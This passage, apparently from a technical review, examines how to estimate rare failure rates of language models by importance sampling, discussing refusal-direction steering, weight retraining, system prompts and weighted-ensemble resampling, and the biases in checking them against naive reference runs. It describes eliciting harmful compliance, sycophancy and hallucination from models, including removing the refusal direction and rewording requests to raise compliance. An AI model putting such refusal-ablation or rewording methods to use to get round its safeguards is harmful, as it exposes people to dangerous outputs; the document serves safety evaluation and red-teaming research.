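A reference run with no hits is consistent with every estimate well below the run's upper limit. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues report a reweighted estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. A run of 10,000 naive samples would almost certainly contain no hits whether that estimate were right or the true rate were a million times higher. Checking the estimate for a tenfold error would take 200 billion naive samples.

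Leaving such prompts out of the comparison creates a selection effect. When Angell and colleagues compare their estimates with naive ones, they exclude every request whose reference run had no hits. For a request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵, about 90% of runs of 10,000 samples have no hits. In the rest, the lowest possible naive estimate is one in 10,000, which is ten times too high. On average, a request with true rate p that remains in the comparison has a naive estimate of

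p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| True rate | Chance of remaining in the comparison | Average naive estimate if it remains | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Almost 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | None |
| 10⁻⁴ | 63% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 times |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.5 times |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 times |

An accurate reweighted estimate of 10⁻⁵ would therefore look tenfold too low, while an estimate of 10⁻⁴ would look accurate despite being tenfold too high. Importance sampling is also most needed for the excluded requests. For Olmo-3-7B, this rule leaves only 56 of the 313 requests in the comparison.

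The rule also discards evidence against the method. If the reweighted estimate for a request is 10⁻³ and the reference run has no hits, the rule excludes the request, even though the estimate is almost certainly too high. If it were accurate, only about 0.005% of reference runs would have no hits. Angell and colleagues also raise every estimate below 10⁻⁶ to that value, so an estimate of zero looks the same as one of 10⁻⁷.

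An evaluator who wants to compare only requests with measurable rates can split the reference run in two, using the first half to choose which requests to keep and the second to compute the naive estimates. These estimates remain unbiased because the second half is independent of the selection. Selection also does little harm if requests need many hits to be kept. Xun and colleagues keep only prompt–behaviour pairs with at least 500 hits, where chance changes the estimate by only about 4.5%.

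Stopping the reference run at its first hit causes a similar bias. If the first hit comes on sample N and the evaluator reports 1/N, the estimate averages about p × ln(1/p), where p is the true rate. The average is too high because a few very early hits give estimates far above p. When p is 10⁻⁵, the average is about 11.5 times the true rate. The evaluator should fix the size of the run in advance.

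The reference's own error also limits how accurate a method can be shown to be. If a method has relative error e and the reference has k hits, the typical relative difference between their estimates is about √(e² + 1/k). Liu and colleagues report relative errors as low as 1.0%, but their reference has 13 hits and therefore a relative standard error of 28%, so a match that close is mostly luck. Demonstrating 1% accuracy would take about 10,000 hits, or 800 million samples at their event's rate.

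### Events with computable probabilities

When naive sampling can't reach the rate, the evaluator can test the method on a different event whose probability is easier to calculate. Yang and colleagues use the event that a chosen token appears anywhere in a response. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token, including tokens that it does not go on to draw. They average the following sum over naive responses:

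Σ (probability that the next token is v, given the text so far)

The sum runs over every position up to and including the one where v first appears. Each term is the chance that v appears for the first time at that position. These are mutually exclusive ways for the event to happen, so the average of the sum over naive responses is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. Every response contributes, even if v never appears.

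This estimate is far more precise than one from counting hits. For a token with a probability of 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ in a 50-token response, about a million responses give a relative standard error of 0.74%. Counting hits in the same responses would almost certainly give zero, and would need about 4.6 trillion responses to match that precision. The same set of responses also provides a reference for every other token in the vocabulary.

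The advantage is smaller for more complicated events. If three tokens must all appear, a response contributes to the estimate only at positions where two have already appeared and the third is still missing. Half a million responses then give an error of 9% at a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. For an event based on a profanity classifier, Yang and colleagues count hits instead, and the error is 15–18% at probabilities just below 10⁻⁴.

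These references revealed a failure that a standard convergence check missed. Yang and colleagues tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* on five tokens. The method repeatedly cuts off a response at a random point, regenerates the rest and tends to keep versions closer to the event. It gave reasonable estimates for the two most common tokens, with probabilities of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. For the other three, with probabilities from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, it found no hits and returned zero. The convergence check compares separate sampling chains with each other, so chains that have all missed the event can agree perfectly and pass.

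A good result on tokens is weaker evidence about how well the method works on harmful answers. Yang and colleagues guide their proposal with the target token's probability, which is closely matched to the event, but few real failures have such a direct signal. They chose these events because they could verify the probabilities, and they acknowledge that realistic failures with precise references are still lacking.

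### Easier events and second methods

The evaluator can stay closer to the failure of interest by relaxing its definition, for example by lowering the judge's cut-off until naive sampling finds enough hits. The evaluator then needs to retune the proposal for the relaxed event, as Liu and colleagues' results show. They took samples from a steered proposal tuned for toxic stories that scored at least 5 and reused them at lower cut-offs.

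| Cut-off | Naive estimate | Reused reweighted estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% too high |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% too low |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 36% too low |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ | 58% too low |

The reference at the lowest cut-off has about 300 hits and an error of 6%, so the 58% shortfall is too large to be sampling error in the reference. An evaluator with a reference only for that cut-off might have rejected a proposal that seems to work well for its intended event. Retuning the proposal for the lower cut-off avoids this, but the check then tests the procedure for building proposals, not the proposal used for the rare event. A procedure that finds every common kind of failure may still miss some kinds when failures are rarer. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* similarly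 notes that results from testing estimators on small problems may not carry over to hard ones.

A second unbiased method can also serve as a check, especially if it has different weaknesses. Disagreement between the two methods is more informative than agreement. A non-negative unbiased estimate is rarely far above the true rate, so a large gap usually means that the lower estimate has missed something. In the two-path example, a second method that reliably finds B would return about 10⁻⁵ and show that the first method's 10⁻⁶ is too low.

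Two methods can also agree because they have missed the same failures. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood* reports an observation by the statistician Iain Murray that seemingly very different algorithms can give nearly the same value with high confidence and both be far from the truth. In a mild example from Yang and colleagues' five-token comparison, their own method gave 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the token "atten" and the method that regenerates parts of responses gave 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, while the reference probability was 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. The agreement was probably a coincidence, since the second method found fewer than ten hits, but without the reference an evaluator could have thought it confirmed an estimate that was 35% too low.

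### Bounds from both sides

Any non-negative unbiased estimate provides a lower limit, and bidirectional Monte Carlo adds an upper limit based on a known failure. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood* introduced the approach for statistical models. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models.

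For a plain reweighted estimate, the procedure is short. The evaluator obtains one naive hit y*, draws n − 1 samples from the proposal, and averages the weights as if y* had come from the proposal too:

upper estimate = [w(y*) + Σ w(y) h(y)] / n

where the sum covers the n − 1 proposal samples. Planting a real failure changes how often each kind of run occurs. A run that would have given an estimate of ten times the true rate becomes ten times as common, and a run that would have given a tenth of it becomes ten times rarer. As a result, the reciprocal of the upper estimate averages at most 1/p. Applying Markov's inequality to the reciprocal gives

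probability(upper estimate < p/c) < 1/c

The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 20 times the upper estimate.

In the two-path example, an ordinary run of 1,000 samples usually gives 10⁻⁶. The planted failure is B nine times out of ten, and the upper estimate is then about 9 × 10⁻⁴ (0.9/1,000). The 900-fold gap shows that the proposal covers the failures badly, even though the ordinary run's weights look perfect. With a million proposal samples, both estimates would be around 10⁻⁵, with a relative standard error of about 30%.

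The planted response has to be a random draw from the target model's failures. If the evaluator uses a hit from the proposal instead, that hit will almost always be A, and the upper estimate will be 10⁻⁶ again. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood* warns that, with approximate samples, the supposed upper bound can be too low when the sampler has missed an important region.

When statisticians simulate data, they can draw a model's hidden values first and generate the data from them. Those hidden values are then an exact sample given the data. This method doesn't work for a language model's failures on a fixed prompt, and finding a failure by naive sampling takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on TinyStories-33M, using stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding exact samples could take hundreds of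 thousands of naive draws. Once they had one exact sample, a trained proposal brought the bounds close together with orders of magnitude fewer samples than naive sampling needed.

This means the method takes about as much compute as the four-hit check, and its formal guarantee isn't much tighter than the one from simple counting. With five planted failures in five independent runs, the evaluator can be about 97% confident that the true rate is at most twice the largest upper estimate. But the Clopper–Pearson interval for five naive hits spans only a factor of seven. The method is mainly useful for checking whether the proposal covers the failures well enough for its other estimates to be credible.

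### Pooling the two runs

After a reference run, the evaluator may want to combine its estimate with the reweighted one. A weighted average of two unbiased estimates is unbiased if the evaluator fixes the averaging weights in advance. If the two variances were known, it would be best to weight each estimate by the reciprocal of its variance. Using estimated variances instead can make the combined estimate very inaccurate.

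In the two-path example, a typical reweighted run of 1,000 samples gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶ with an estimated standard error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. A naive reference run of a million samples with ten hits gives 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times larger. Inverse-variance weighting therefore gives the reweighted estimate 10,000 times as much weight, and the pooled estimate is 1.001 × 10⁻⁶, which hides the error that the reference run revealed. With the true variances, the reweighted estimate would have received about 0.1% of the weight instead of 99.99%.

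Weighting each run by the inverse of its estimated variance makes the pooled estimate too low on average when a few samples can have very large weights. *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2019) traces this bias to a positive correlation between the runs' estimates and their estimated variances, which gives the highest estimates the least influence. The problem is worse for a run with no hits, because its estimate and estimated variance are both zero and the formula would give it infinite weight.

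Owen and Zhou also prove that if the variance of round k of an adaptive method is proportional to k^(−y), for any y between 0 and 1, weighting the rounds in proportion to √k gives a pooled variance at most 12.5% above the best possible. This bound doesn't apply to pooling a naive run with a reweighted run, whose variances may differ by any factor.

Weighting the two estimates by sample size is safe in the two-path example, where the reweighted run gets only 0.1% of the weight. Yang and colleagues do something similar when estimating how many samples a strict accuracy target would require. They keep their weighted samples and add naive ones simulated from the known reference probability. But if the proposal is good, weighting by sample size loses most of the precision gained by reweighting.

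The evaluator can avoid choosing weights for the two estimates by pooling the samples themselves. With n₁ samples from the proposal and n₂ naive samples, the pooled estimate is

estimate = Σ P(y) h(y) / [n₁ Q(y) + n₂ P(y)]

where the sum covers all the samples from both runs. The denominator is the number of times the evaluator would expect to draw y in the two runs together. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that the evaluator fixes n₁ and n₂ in advance. The evaluator also has to compute Q(y) for the naive hits, which is cheap because there are few of them.

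Each hit adds at most 1/n₂ to the pooled estimate, which is what it would add to a purely naive one. The relative standard error is therefore at most 1/√(n₂p), however badly the proposal covers the failures. In the two-path example, the weighted samples determine A's contribution precisely and the naive samples provide B's. The pooled estimate is about 10⁻⁵, with an error of 30%. If the proposal had covered both answers in proportion, the same formula would have given an error of about 3%.

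## How accurate are estimates drawn from steered or retrained models?

Evaluators usually build a proposal by steering the target model's internal activations, retraining its weights, or using a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) to request the failure. Three studies from 2026 tested such proposals against large reference runs. Angell and colleagues report that a steered proposal needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling. Yang and colleagues report that a retrained proposal reduces total computation more than 800-fold. Xun and colleagues compared about a dozen methods and found none that both took few resources to build and was faithful to the target model's real failures.

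### Steering a model away from refusal

Angell and colleagues build on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. To find the direction, they run the target model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. For each layer and token position, they average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other to get a candidate direction. They use 64 more prompts to choose a candidate whose removal makes the model comply with harmful requests but barely changes its answers to harmless ones.

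During sampling, the software removes part of each activation that lies along this direction. With h for the activation and r for the direction, scaled to length 1,

steered activation = h − λ(r · h)r

The steering strength λ runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which removes the refusal component completely. Stronger steering makes harmful answers more common but also moves the proposal further from the target model, which makes the weights more uneven. The other two settings, the blending share and the point at which the target model takes over, bring the proposal closer to the target model again.

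The cross-entropy method chooses all three settings. It looks for the proposal Q that maximises

Σ w(y) h(y) ln Q(y)

where the sum covers trial responses drawn under random settings, w is the weight, and h here is the judge's verdict. Angell and colleagues compute this on a tenth of the requests and use the winning settings for every request. For each request, w × h averages to the request's failure rate. If the sum pools the requests without rescaling them, as the published formula suggests, a request with a failure rate of 10⁻² has 10,000 times as much influence on the settings as one with a rate of 10⁻⁶. The chosen proposal would then suit the requests that need importance sampling least.

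### Checking 1,000 weighted samples against 10,000 naive ones

Angell and colleagues compared two estimates for each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, one from 1,000 steered samples and one from 10,000 naive samples. They plotted the pairs on logarithmic axes, leaving out requests for which naive sampling produced no hits. Most points lie close to the line where the two estimates agree.

The claimed saving matches the ratio of the sample sizes in these tests, which compared 1,000 or 500 weighted samples with 10,000 naive ones. Agreement with the naive estimate is stronger evidence of accuracy when failures are more common. At a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 naive samples give a relative standard error of about 10%, so agreement is a fairly demanding test. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, the relative standard error is 100%, so even a poor estimate could agree.

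A second comparison tracks the average log ratio between each estimate and the reference as the sample grows. Steered estimates approached the reference faster than naive ones did. But a naive run often returns zero, which has no logarithm, so zeros must be replaced with a small floor value. Angell and colleagues use 10⁻⁶. With that floor, a naive run of 100 samples at a true rate of 10⁻³ usually counts as three orders of magnitude too low. With a floor of 10⁻⁹, the same run would count as six orders too low, so the size of steering's advantage at small sample sizes depends partly on the choice of floor.

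They also tested whether the cross-entropy method picks good settings. For every target model, the chosen proposal had a lower mean squared error than proposals with other steering strengths. If they computed this error on the probabilities themselves, common failures dominate it. A 10% error on a rate of 0.1 adds 10⁻⁴ to the squared error, while estimating a rate of 10⁻⁴ as zero adds only 10⁻⁸. In that case, the test provides little evidence about the rarest failures.

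The method also worked on failures other than compliance with harmful requests. Angell and colleagues tested it on 20 leading but harmless prompts for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and 20 for hallucination (making up facts). One hallucination prompt asks about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific tree octopus. Instead of removing a refusal direction, they added a vector that encourages the trait. On both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted estimates were at least as accurate as naive ones at every sample size, and the advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. They chose prompts on which the traits were common enough to measure with 10,000 naive samples, so these tests don't cover very low rates either.

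### A less favourable rerun

Liu and colleagues ran the steering method as a baseline for their own method. They allowed each run 1,024 samples in total on single StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged five runs. The last column below gives the error that naive sampling would typically have with the same number of samples.

| Type of request | Naive rate from 10,000 samples | Hit rate of steered proposal | Steered estimate | Error | Typical naive error |
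|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% | 31% too low | 9% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% | 44% too low | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% | 129% too high | 28% |

Steering did worse than naive sampling would have done, probably because the steered proposal produced harmful answers less often than the target model did on two of the three requests. A proposal that doesn't make the event more common has no advantage to offset the extra variation in its weights.

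These results are compatible with the original plots. An estimate that is 44% too low is only a quarter of an order of magnitude from the reference, and would look close to the line on axes that span six orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues also had less tuning data than a tenth of StrongREJECT provides, and they were testing a competitor to their own method. But their results show that the 10-fold to 20-fold saving isn't guaranteed.

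Their children's-story test shows the opposite problem. The steered proposal produced toxic stories 45% of the time, about 36,000 times as often as the target model. Yet the standard deviation of its estimates was 3.0 times the reference rate, compared with about 2.4 times for naive sampling with the same budget. The toxic stories' weights were so uneven that producing more of them did not reduce the variance.

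### Estimates that no reference can check

Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4's failure rate is 5.0 × 10⁻¹² on a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Markov's inequality gives a lower limit of a twentieth of that estimate, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, with 95% confidence. A naive run of 10,000 samples with no failures gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is nine orders of magnitude above the lower limit.

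A mild rewording of the request, asking for ways to belittle someone based on their gender, raised the estimate by a factor of 300 million, to 1.5 × 10⁻³. This was the highest estimate from 25 rewordings, so some increase was likely. The model may be that sensitive to wording, but the run on the original request may also have missed the most likely kinds of harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, a different rewording raised the estimate from zero to 0.14. If that zero is exact, the proposal, which was supposed to make harmful answers common, never produced one for the original request.

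The high estimates are more trustworthy. Angell and colleagues took 100 requests, picked the rewording of each that had the highest estimate, and drew 100 naive samples for every original and chosen rewording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the rewordings. We would expect this from the lopsided errors of unbiased estimates. A large estimate is seldom far too high, but a tiny one may miss almost all of the true failure rate.

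### Two ways to mix in the target model

An evaluator can protect an estimate against very large weights by drawing some samples from the target model. How well this works depends heavily on whether the evaluator chooses which model to sample from once per response or at every token.

In a defensive mixture, the evaluator chooses a source for each whole response, using the target model with probability α and the steered model otherwise. The probability of drawing response y is then

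αP(y) + (1 − α)Q(y)

The mixture's probability of y is never below αP(y), so no weight can exceed 1/α. The relative standard error is at most 1/√(αnp), roughly what αn naive samples would give. Mixing can raise the average squared contribution of a sample, but only by a factor of up to 1/(1 − α), an increase of at most 11% when α is 0.1. Pooling naive and weighted samples with a shared denominator, as described in the previous section, has the same effect.

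Angell and colleagues instead blend the probabilities at every token. Each token's ratio is therefore at most 1/α, and the weight after L blended tokens is at most α^(−L).

| Target model's share α | Limit when mixing whole responses | Limit with 4 blended tokens | Limit with 16 | Limit with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 256 | 4 × 10⁹ | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 | 66,000 | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 100 | 2 × 10⁶ |

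A weight approaches the limit when the steered model gives almost no probability to any of the blended tokens. With α = 0.5 and 16 blended tokens, the proposal produces such a response about 66,000 times less often than the target model does, so naive sampling would be a much better way to find it.

Blending still has the benefit of making the steered responses follow the target model's wording more closely. A defensive mixture only adds ordinary responses and leaves the steered ones unchanged. An evaluator can use both by drawing most responses from a blended proposal and the rest from the target model.

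Neither limit makes a small estimate reliable. In the two-path example, the proposal rarely produces answer B, which causes nine tenths of the failures. A defensive mixture with α = 0.5 lowers the limit on B's weight to 2, but that weight was already only 0.9. The mixture still produces B only about once in 100,000 samples, so a run of 1,000 will almost always miss it.

### Retraining the weights

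Steering changes a model in one or a few directions. Yang and colleagues instead retrain its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns text into token probabilities. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, gives the proposal more freedom to change different parts of a response in different ways.

Training starts from an exact copy of the target model. At each step, the program draws 128 responses from the current proposal and adjusts its weights to increase the average of

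S(y) − λR(y)

S is a signal that rises as the proposal moves towards the event. R adds up the reverse KL divergence between the proposal's and the target model's token probabilities at every position, so it penalises unnecessary changes. The program adjusts the penalty strength λ (unrelated to the steering strength above) after each step, using the effective sample size as feedback. To save computing resources, it trains only a small set of added parameters, a technique known as LoRA. After 300 steps, it freezes the proposal and draws new responses for the estimate.

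A method that learns from observed failures can't start learning until it finds one, which would take about 100 million naive samples at a failure rate of 10⁻⁸. The signal S solves this problem, which also affects steering. When the event is that a chosen token appears in the response, S is the average log-probability of that token across all positions. S is informative even when the token never appears, so training needs no examples of the event.

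Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a single token. The others required three tokens (in a set order or any order) or a high score from a profanity classifier. The rarest event had a probability of about 10⁻⁹. The reference probabilities for single-token events were precise to within about 1%.

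### Measuring error in orders of magnitude

To compare methods, Yang and colleagues use a measure that they call quantile log error. They repeat the estimate many times, calculate

|log₁₀(estimate / true rate)|

for each run, and take the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true rate. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

The usual alternative, relative mean squared error, barely penalises underestimates and often misses rare large errors, as earlier sections explained, so it can rank a worse estimator above a better one. Suppose one estimator always returns a hundredth of the true rate, while another is exactly right in 99% of runs and 20 times too high in the rest. The first has a relative mean squared error of 0.98 and the second has 3.6, so the first appears better even though it is useless. Their quantile log errors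 are 2 and 0, which matches how useful each is in a typical run.

However, this measure excludes the worst 5% of runs. An estimator that returned a millionth of the true rate in 4% of runs could still have a quantile log error near zero. Yang and colleagues also average the measure across events, so the error for a single event can be much larger than the average.

Across 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 samples each had an average quantile log error of 1.17, or a factor of about 15. For an event with a true rate of 10⁻⁸, 95% of estimates would typically fall between 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. These estimates are imprecise, but naive sampling with 128 samples would almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

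### Where the 800-fold saving comes from

Yang and colleagues also measured how many samples each method needs to bring the quantile log error down to 1. Naive sampling needs about 3/p, because a run needs about three expected hits for a 95% chance of at least one. The next table compares this with the retrained proposal. Each single-token row is an average over ten events, and the last column includes training.

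| Event on GPT-2 Small | True rate | Naive samples | Weighted samples | Saving in samples | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10-token response | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 250,000-fold | 1,750-fold |
| One token, 50-token response | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000-fold | 949-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |
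| The same words in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196-fold | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and" in any order | 6.57 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 1.8-fold | None; 146 times dearer |

For single tokens in this range, compute savings stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level shown, down to errors of about a factor of three. Most of the compute goes to training. For a 10-token response, training took 213 seconds on one graphics processor, and drawing 349 samples took about two seconds. Naive sampling would have taken more than four days.

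The method's advantage over naive sampling shrinks quickly when the event involves several tokens. If the event is three words in any order, the proposal has to cover six orderings. The method also did less well on the larger model. It needed 1,445 samples on Gemma-2 and 349 on GPT-2, at the same response length and in the same range of rates. In the efficiency comparison, it failed to beat naive sampling on five of the 235 single-token configurations, even before counting the compute used for training.

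A further test suggests that the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the signal matches the event. Yang and colleagues trained a proposal to produce the token "connect" and then used it to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error was lowest for "connect" alone and rose when other tokens could also satisfy the event or when the event required additional tokens. For a failure such as an agent deleting a database, the evaluator would have to devise a signal that favours every likely route to the deletion, and would have no exact probability to check the estimate against.

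Yang and colleagues also tried steering with the same signal, but steering vectors trained by gradient descent saved fewer samples than retrained weights did. A version of the cross-entropy method, which tries many steering vectors and keeps the best, gave no measurable saving on 50-token responses. They did not run Angell and colleagues' method, because it needs examples of the event to build its steering direction and hits to tune its settings.

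### Comparing proposals with real failures

Xun and colleagues, most of them at the AI research organisation Transluce, directly examined whether a proposal's hits resemble the target model's. Their benchmark, PosteriorBench, uses a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and 20 ordinary prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. They drew 50 million responses to each prompt, with a limit of 50 tokens per response, and searched them all for seven behaviours that a simple text rule can detect, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or switching to Chinese. They chose 21 pairs of prompt and behaviour as tasks, with rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

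Each method had to build a proposal that shows the behaviour at least 10% of the time. Its only feedback while doing so was whether each response was a hit. The scores are the forward KL divergence, which measures coverage, and the reverse KL divergence, which measures realism. Each response's contribution to the forward score is capped at 50, and a proposal that misses the 10% threshold almost always scores 50.

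Steering and system prompts took little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences (one inference is generating or scoring one response). Fine-tuning on real failures kept improving and caught up after about a million. Almost all the more elaborate training methods did worse than fine-tuning with the same number of inferences, often because they found too few failures to learn from on the tasks where failures were rarest.

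Steering reached the 10% threshold on 12 of the 21 tasks and failed every time on the other nine. Its success depended more on the behaviour than on how rare the behaviour was. In a wider set of 108 pairs, steering always passed for swearing, Chinese characters, long dashes and repeated words. It always failed for mentions of ChatGPT or goblins and for phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y".

Xun and colleagues found that blending a proposal with the target model and then handing over the response lowered both KL scores for every method they combined it with, which supports part of the design that Angell and colleagues chose. Another result goes against that design. For choosing among candidate prompts, a score based on reverse KL worked better than the cross-entropy criterion. When computed from each candidate's own samples, the criterion did about as badly as choosing the prompt with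 the most hits. Pooling all the candidates' samples improved it, but the reverse KL score was still best. The criterion depends on a few heavily weighted hits, which may be missing from a small sample. Xun and colleagues also found that mixing 16 system prompts lowered forward KL compared with using the best single prompt, since different prompts lead to different kinds of failure.

The problems also appeared with larger models and longer responses. System prompts and steering had high KL scores on two models with about 30 billion parameters. Every method did worse on full-length responses scored by a judge model than on the main benchmark.

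### What the KL scores imply for a failure rate

The theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis turns a KL score into a rough sample size. If K is the forward KL between the target model's failures and the proposal's hits, and r is the proposal's hit rate, an accurate estimate takes about

e^K / r

samples. Xun and colleagues give example scores for a task in which the model swears while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged". The true rate is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵.

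| Source of samples | Inferences to build it | Forward KL | Hit rate | Samples implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on real failures | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 18% | 120 |
| Best system prompt | 19,000 | 25.1 | 28% | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Steered model | 33,000 | 50 (the cap) | 20% | 3 × 10²² or more |
| Target model | None | 0 | 0.0056% | 18,000 |

All three proposals swear thousands of times as often as the target model, but two of them would need far more samples than naive sampling because their responses don't resemble the target model's real failures. Those failures are mostly ordinary explanations that contain a swear word, while the system prompt produces short, aggressive rants and the steered model produces strings of broken words.

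Setting the two sample sizes equal gives a break-even point. A proposal needs fewer samples than naive sampling only if

K < ln(r/p)

With a hit rate of 20% on this task, K would have to be below 8.2, so making hits 3,600 times more common helps only if the hits match the target model's failures fairly closely. The formula is approximate, and the required sample is even larger when the weights are very spread out.

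Xun and colleagues tested the prediction by using 960 samples from each proposal to estimate the behaviour's rate. Of the 4,968 proposals that passed the hit-rate threshold, 1,394 needed fewer than 960 samples according to the formula, and their median estimate was only 7% too low. The others mostly gave underestimates, with larger errors for proposals that needed more samples. Forward KL predicted the size of the error well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But an evaluator can't normally use it as a warning, because measuring it requires a collection of the target model's real failures.

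The best system-prompt methods had average errors of 3 to 4.5 on this scale, or factors of roughly 20 to 90. Fine-tuning had the lowest average error, 1.4 (a factor of four), at its largest budget. Adding the blending step reduced this to 1.2.

Even that best result compares poorly with simple counting. At the largest budget, the training examples for fine-tuning come from roughly three million naive samples. On the median task, those samples contain 1,221 hits, enough to measure the rate with a relative standard error of 3%. On the rarest task, they contain about 30, which gives an error of 18%. An evaluator who wants only the failure rate could count these hits and skip the fine-tuning.

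### How far the studies conflict

The largest apparent conflict is between the results of Yang and colleagues and those of Xun and colleagues. A quantile log error of 1.17 equals 2.7 in natural logs. So in 95% of runs, the retrained proposals were typically closer to the truth than the system prompts were on average. This was despite the retrained proposals being tested on events at least 100 times rarer, with 128 samples per estimate instead of 960.

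The most likely reason is the training signal. Yang and colleagues use a signal that measures, at every position, how close the model is to producing the chosen token. Xun and colleagues give each method only hits and misses, because they expect most real failures to come without a finer signal. Both results can be right, but evaluators of harmful behaviour are usually closer to the situation Xun and colleagues test. Researchers could compare the two studies more directly by running Iterative Unalignment on the PosteriorBench tasks to see how much of its advantage remains, since mentioning a goblin is almost the same kind of event as producing a chosen token.

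The conflict over steering is harder to resolve. Angell and colleagues mainly study refusals, where the first few words often determine whether the model complies. Steering briefly may be enough to start a harmful answer, which the target model then finishes in its own words. A model can mention a goblin anywhere in a response, and no similar early step determines whether it will. Steering may therefore work better on refusals than its PosteriorBench scores suggest, although Liu and colleagues found sizeable errors on refusals too in their rerun.

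The reference samples used so far are too small to check these estimates for rare failures. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, a reference of 10,000 naive samples usually contains no hits. If researchers drew 50 million responses to a single StrongREJECT request, as Xun and colleagues did for each of their prompts, they would get about 500 hits and a relative standard error of about 4.5%. They could then score those hits under the steered proposal to measure its coverage directly.

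## Do methods that resample partial responses do better?

Steering and retraining change the model that writes the responses. Resampling methods leave it unchanged, but copy unfinished responses that seem likely to end in a failure and drop some of the others. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the newest of these methods, weighted ensemble sampling. It generally did better than the two proposals they compared it with, but its advantage over naive sampling was small and inconsistent. With the setting they found most dependable, each sample was worth about 2.5 naive samples on one story opening and about two thirds of a naive sample on another.

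### How a weighted ensemble works

Huber and Kim introduced weighted ensembles in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. In the language-model version, a program writes many responses in parallel and pauses at fixed points. The toxic-story test used 14,336 responses of 20 tokens, with a pause every four tokens. Each response starts empty, with a weight of 1/14,336. The program then repeats four steps:

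1. The target model extends every response by four tokens. The weights stay the same.
2. The program sorts the unfinished responses into groups, using either the classifier's score for the text so far or the model's internal activations.
3. It divides the 14,336 places equally among the groups that contain at least one response. It fills each group's places by drawing from that group's members with replacement, with probability proportional to weight.
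4. It divides the group's total weight equally among the responses it drew.

After the last pause, the target model finishes the responses, and the estimate is the total weight of the hits.

Suppose there are eight responses, each with weight 1/8, and at the first pause seven look harmless and one looks suspicious. Each group gets four places. The harmless group has a total weight of 7/8, so each of the four responses drawn from it gets weight 7/32. The suspicious response fills all four places in its group, and each copy gets weight 1/32. The target model now has four chances instead of one to turn that opening into a failure, each with a quarter of the original weight.

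The estimate is unbiased even if the grouping depends on what the program has seen so far, provided that every occupied group gets at least one place. The proof uses the sum, over all responses, of each response's weight times the probability that the target model would finish it as a failure. At the start every response is empty, so this total is the failure rate p. Extending the responses doesn't change the total on average, because a text's failure probability is the average over its possible continuations. Resampling doesn't change it on average either. In a group with total weight W and n places, a response with weight w gets n × w/W copies on average, each with weight W/n, so the copies' total weight is w on average. Once the responses are complete, each failure probability is 1 or 0, and the total equals the estimate.

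The evaluator doesn't have to calculate P(y)/Q(y), so mismatched sampling and scoring software can't distort the weights. Grouping by score requires only a way to make the model continue a given text, not access to the model's internals. Each weight is also limited to about M/N, where M is the number of occupied groups and N is the number of responses. This limit is M times the weight of a naive sample.

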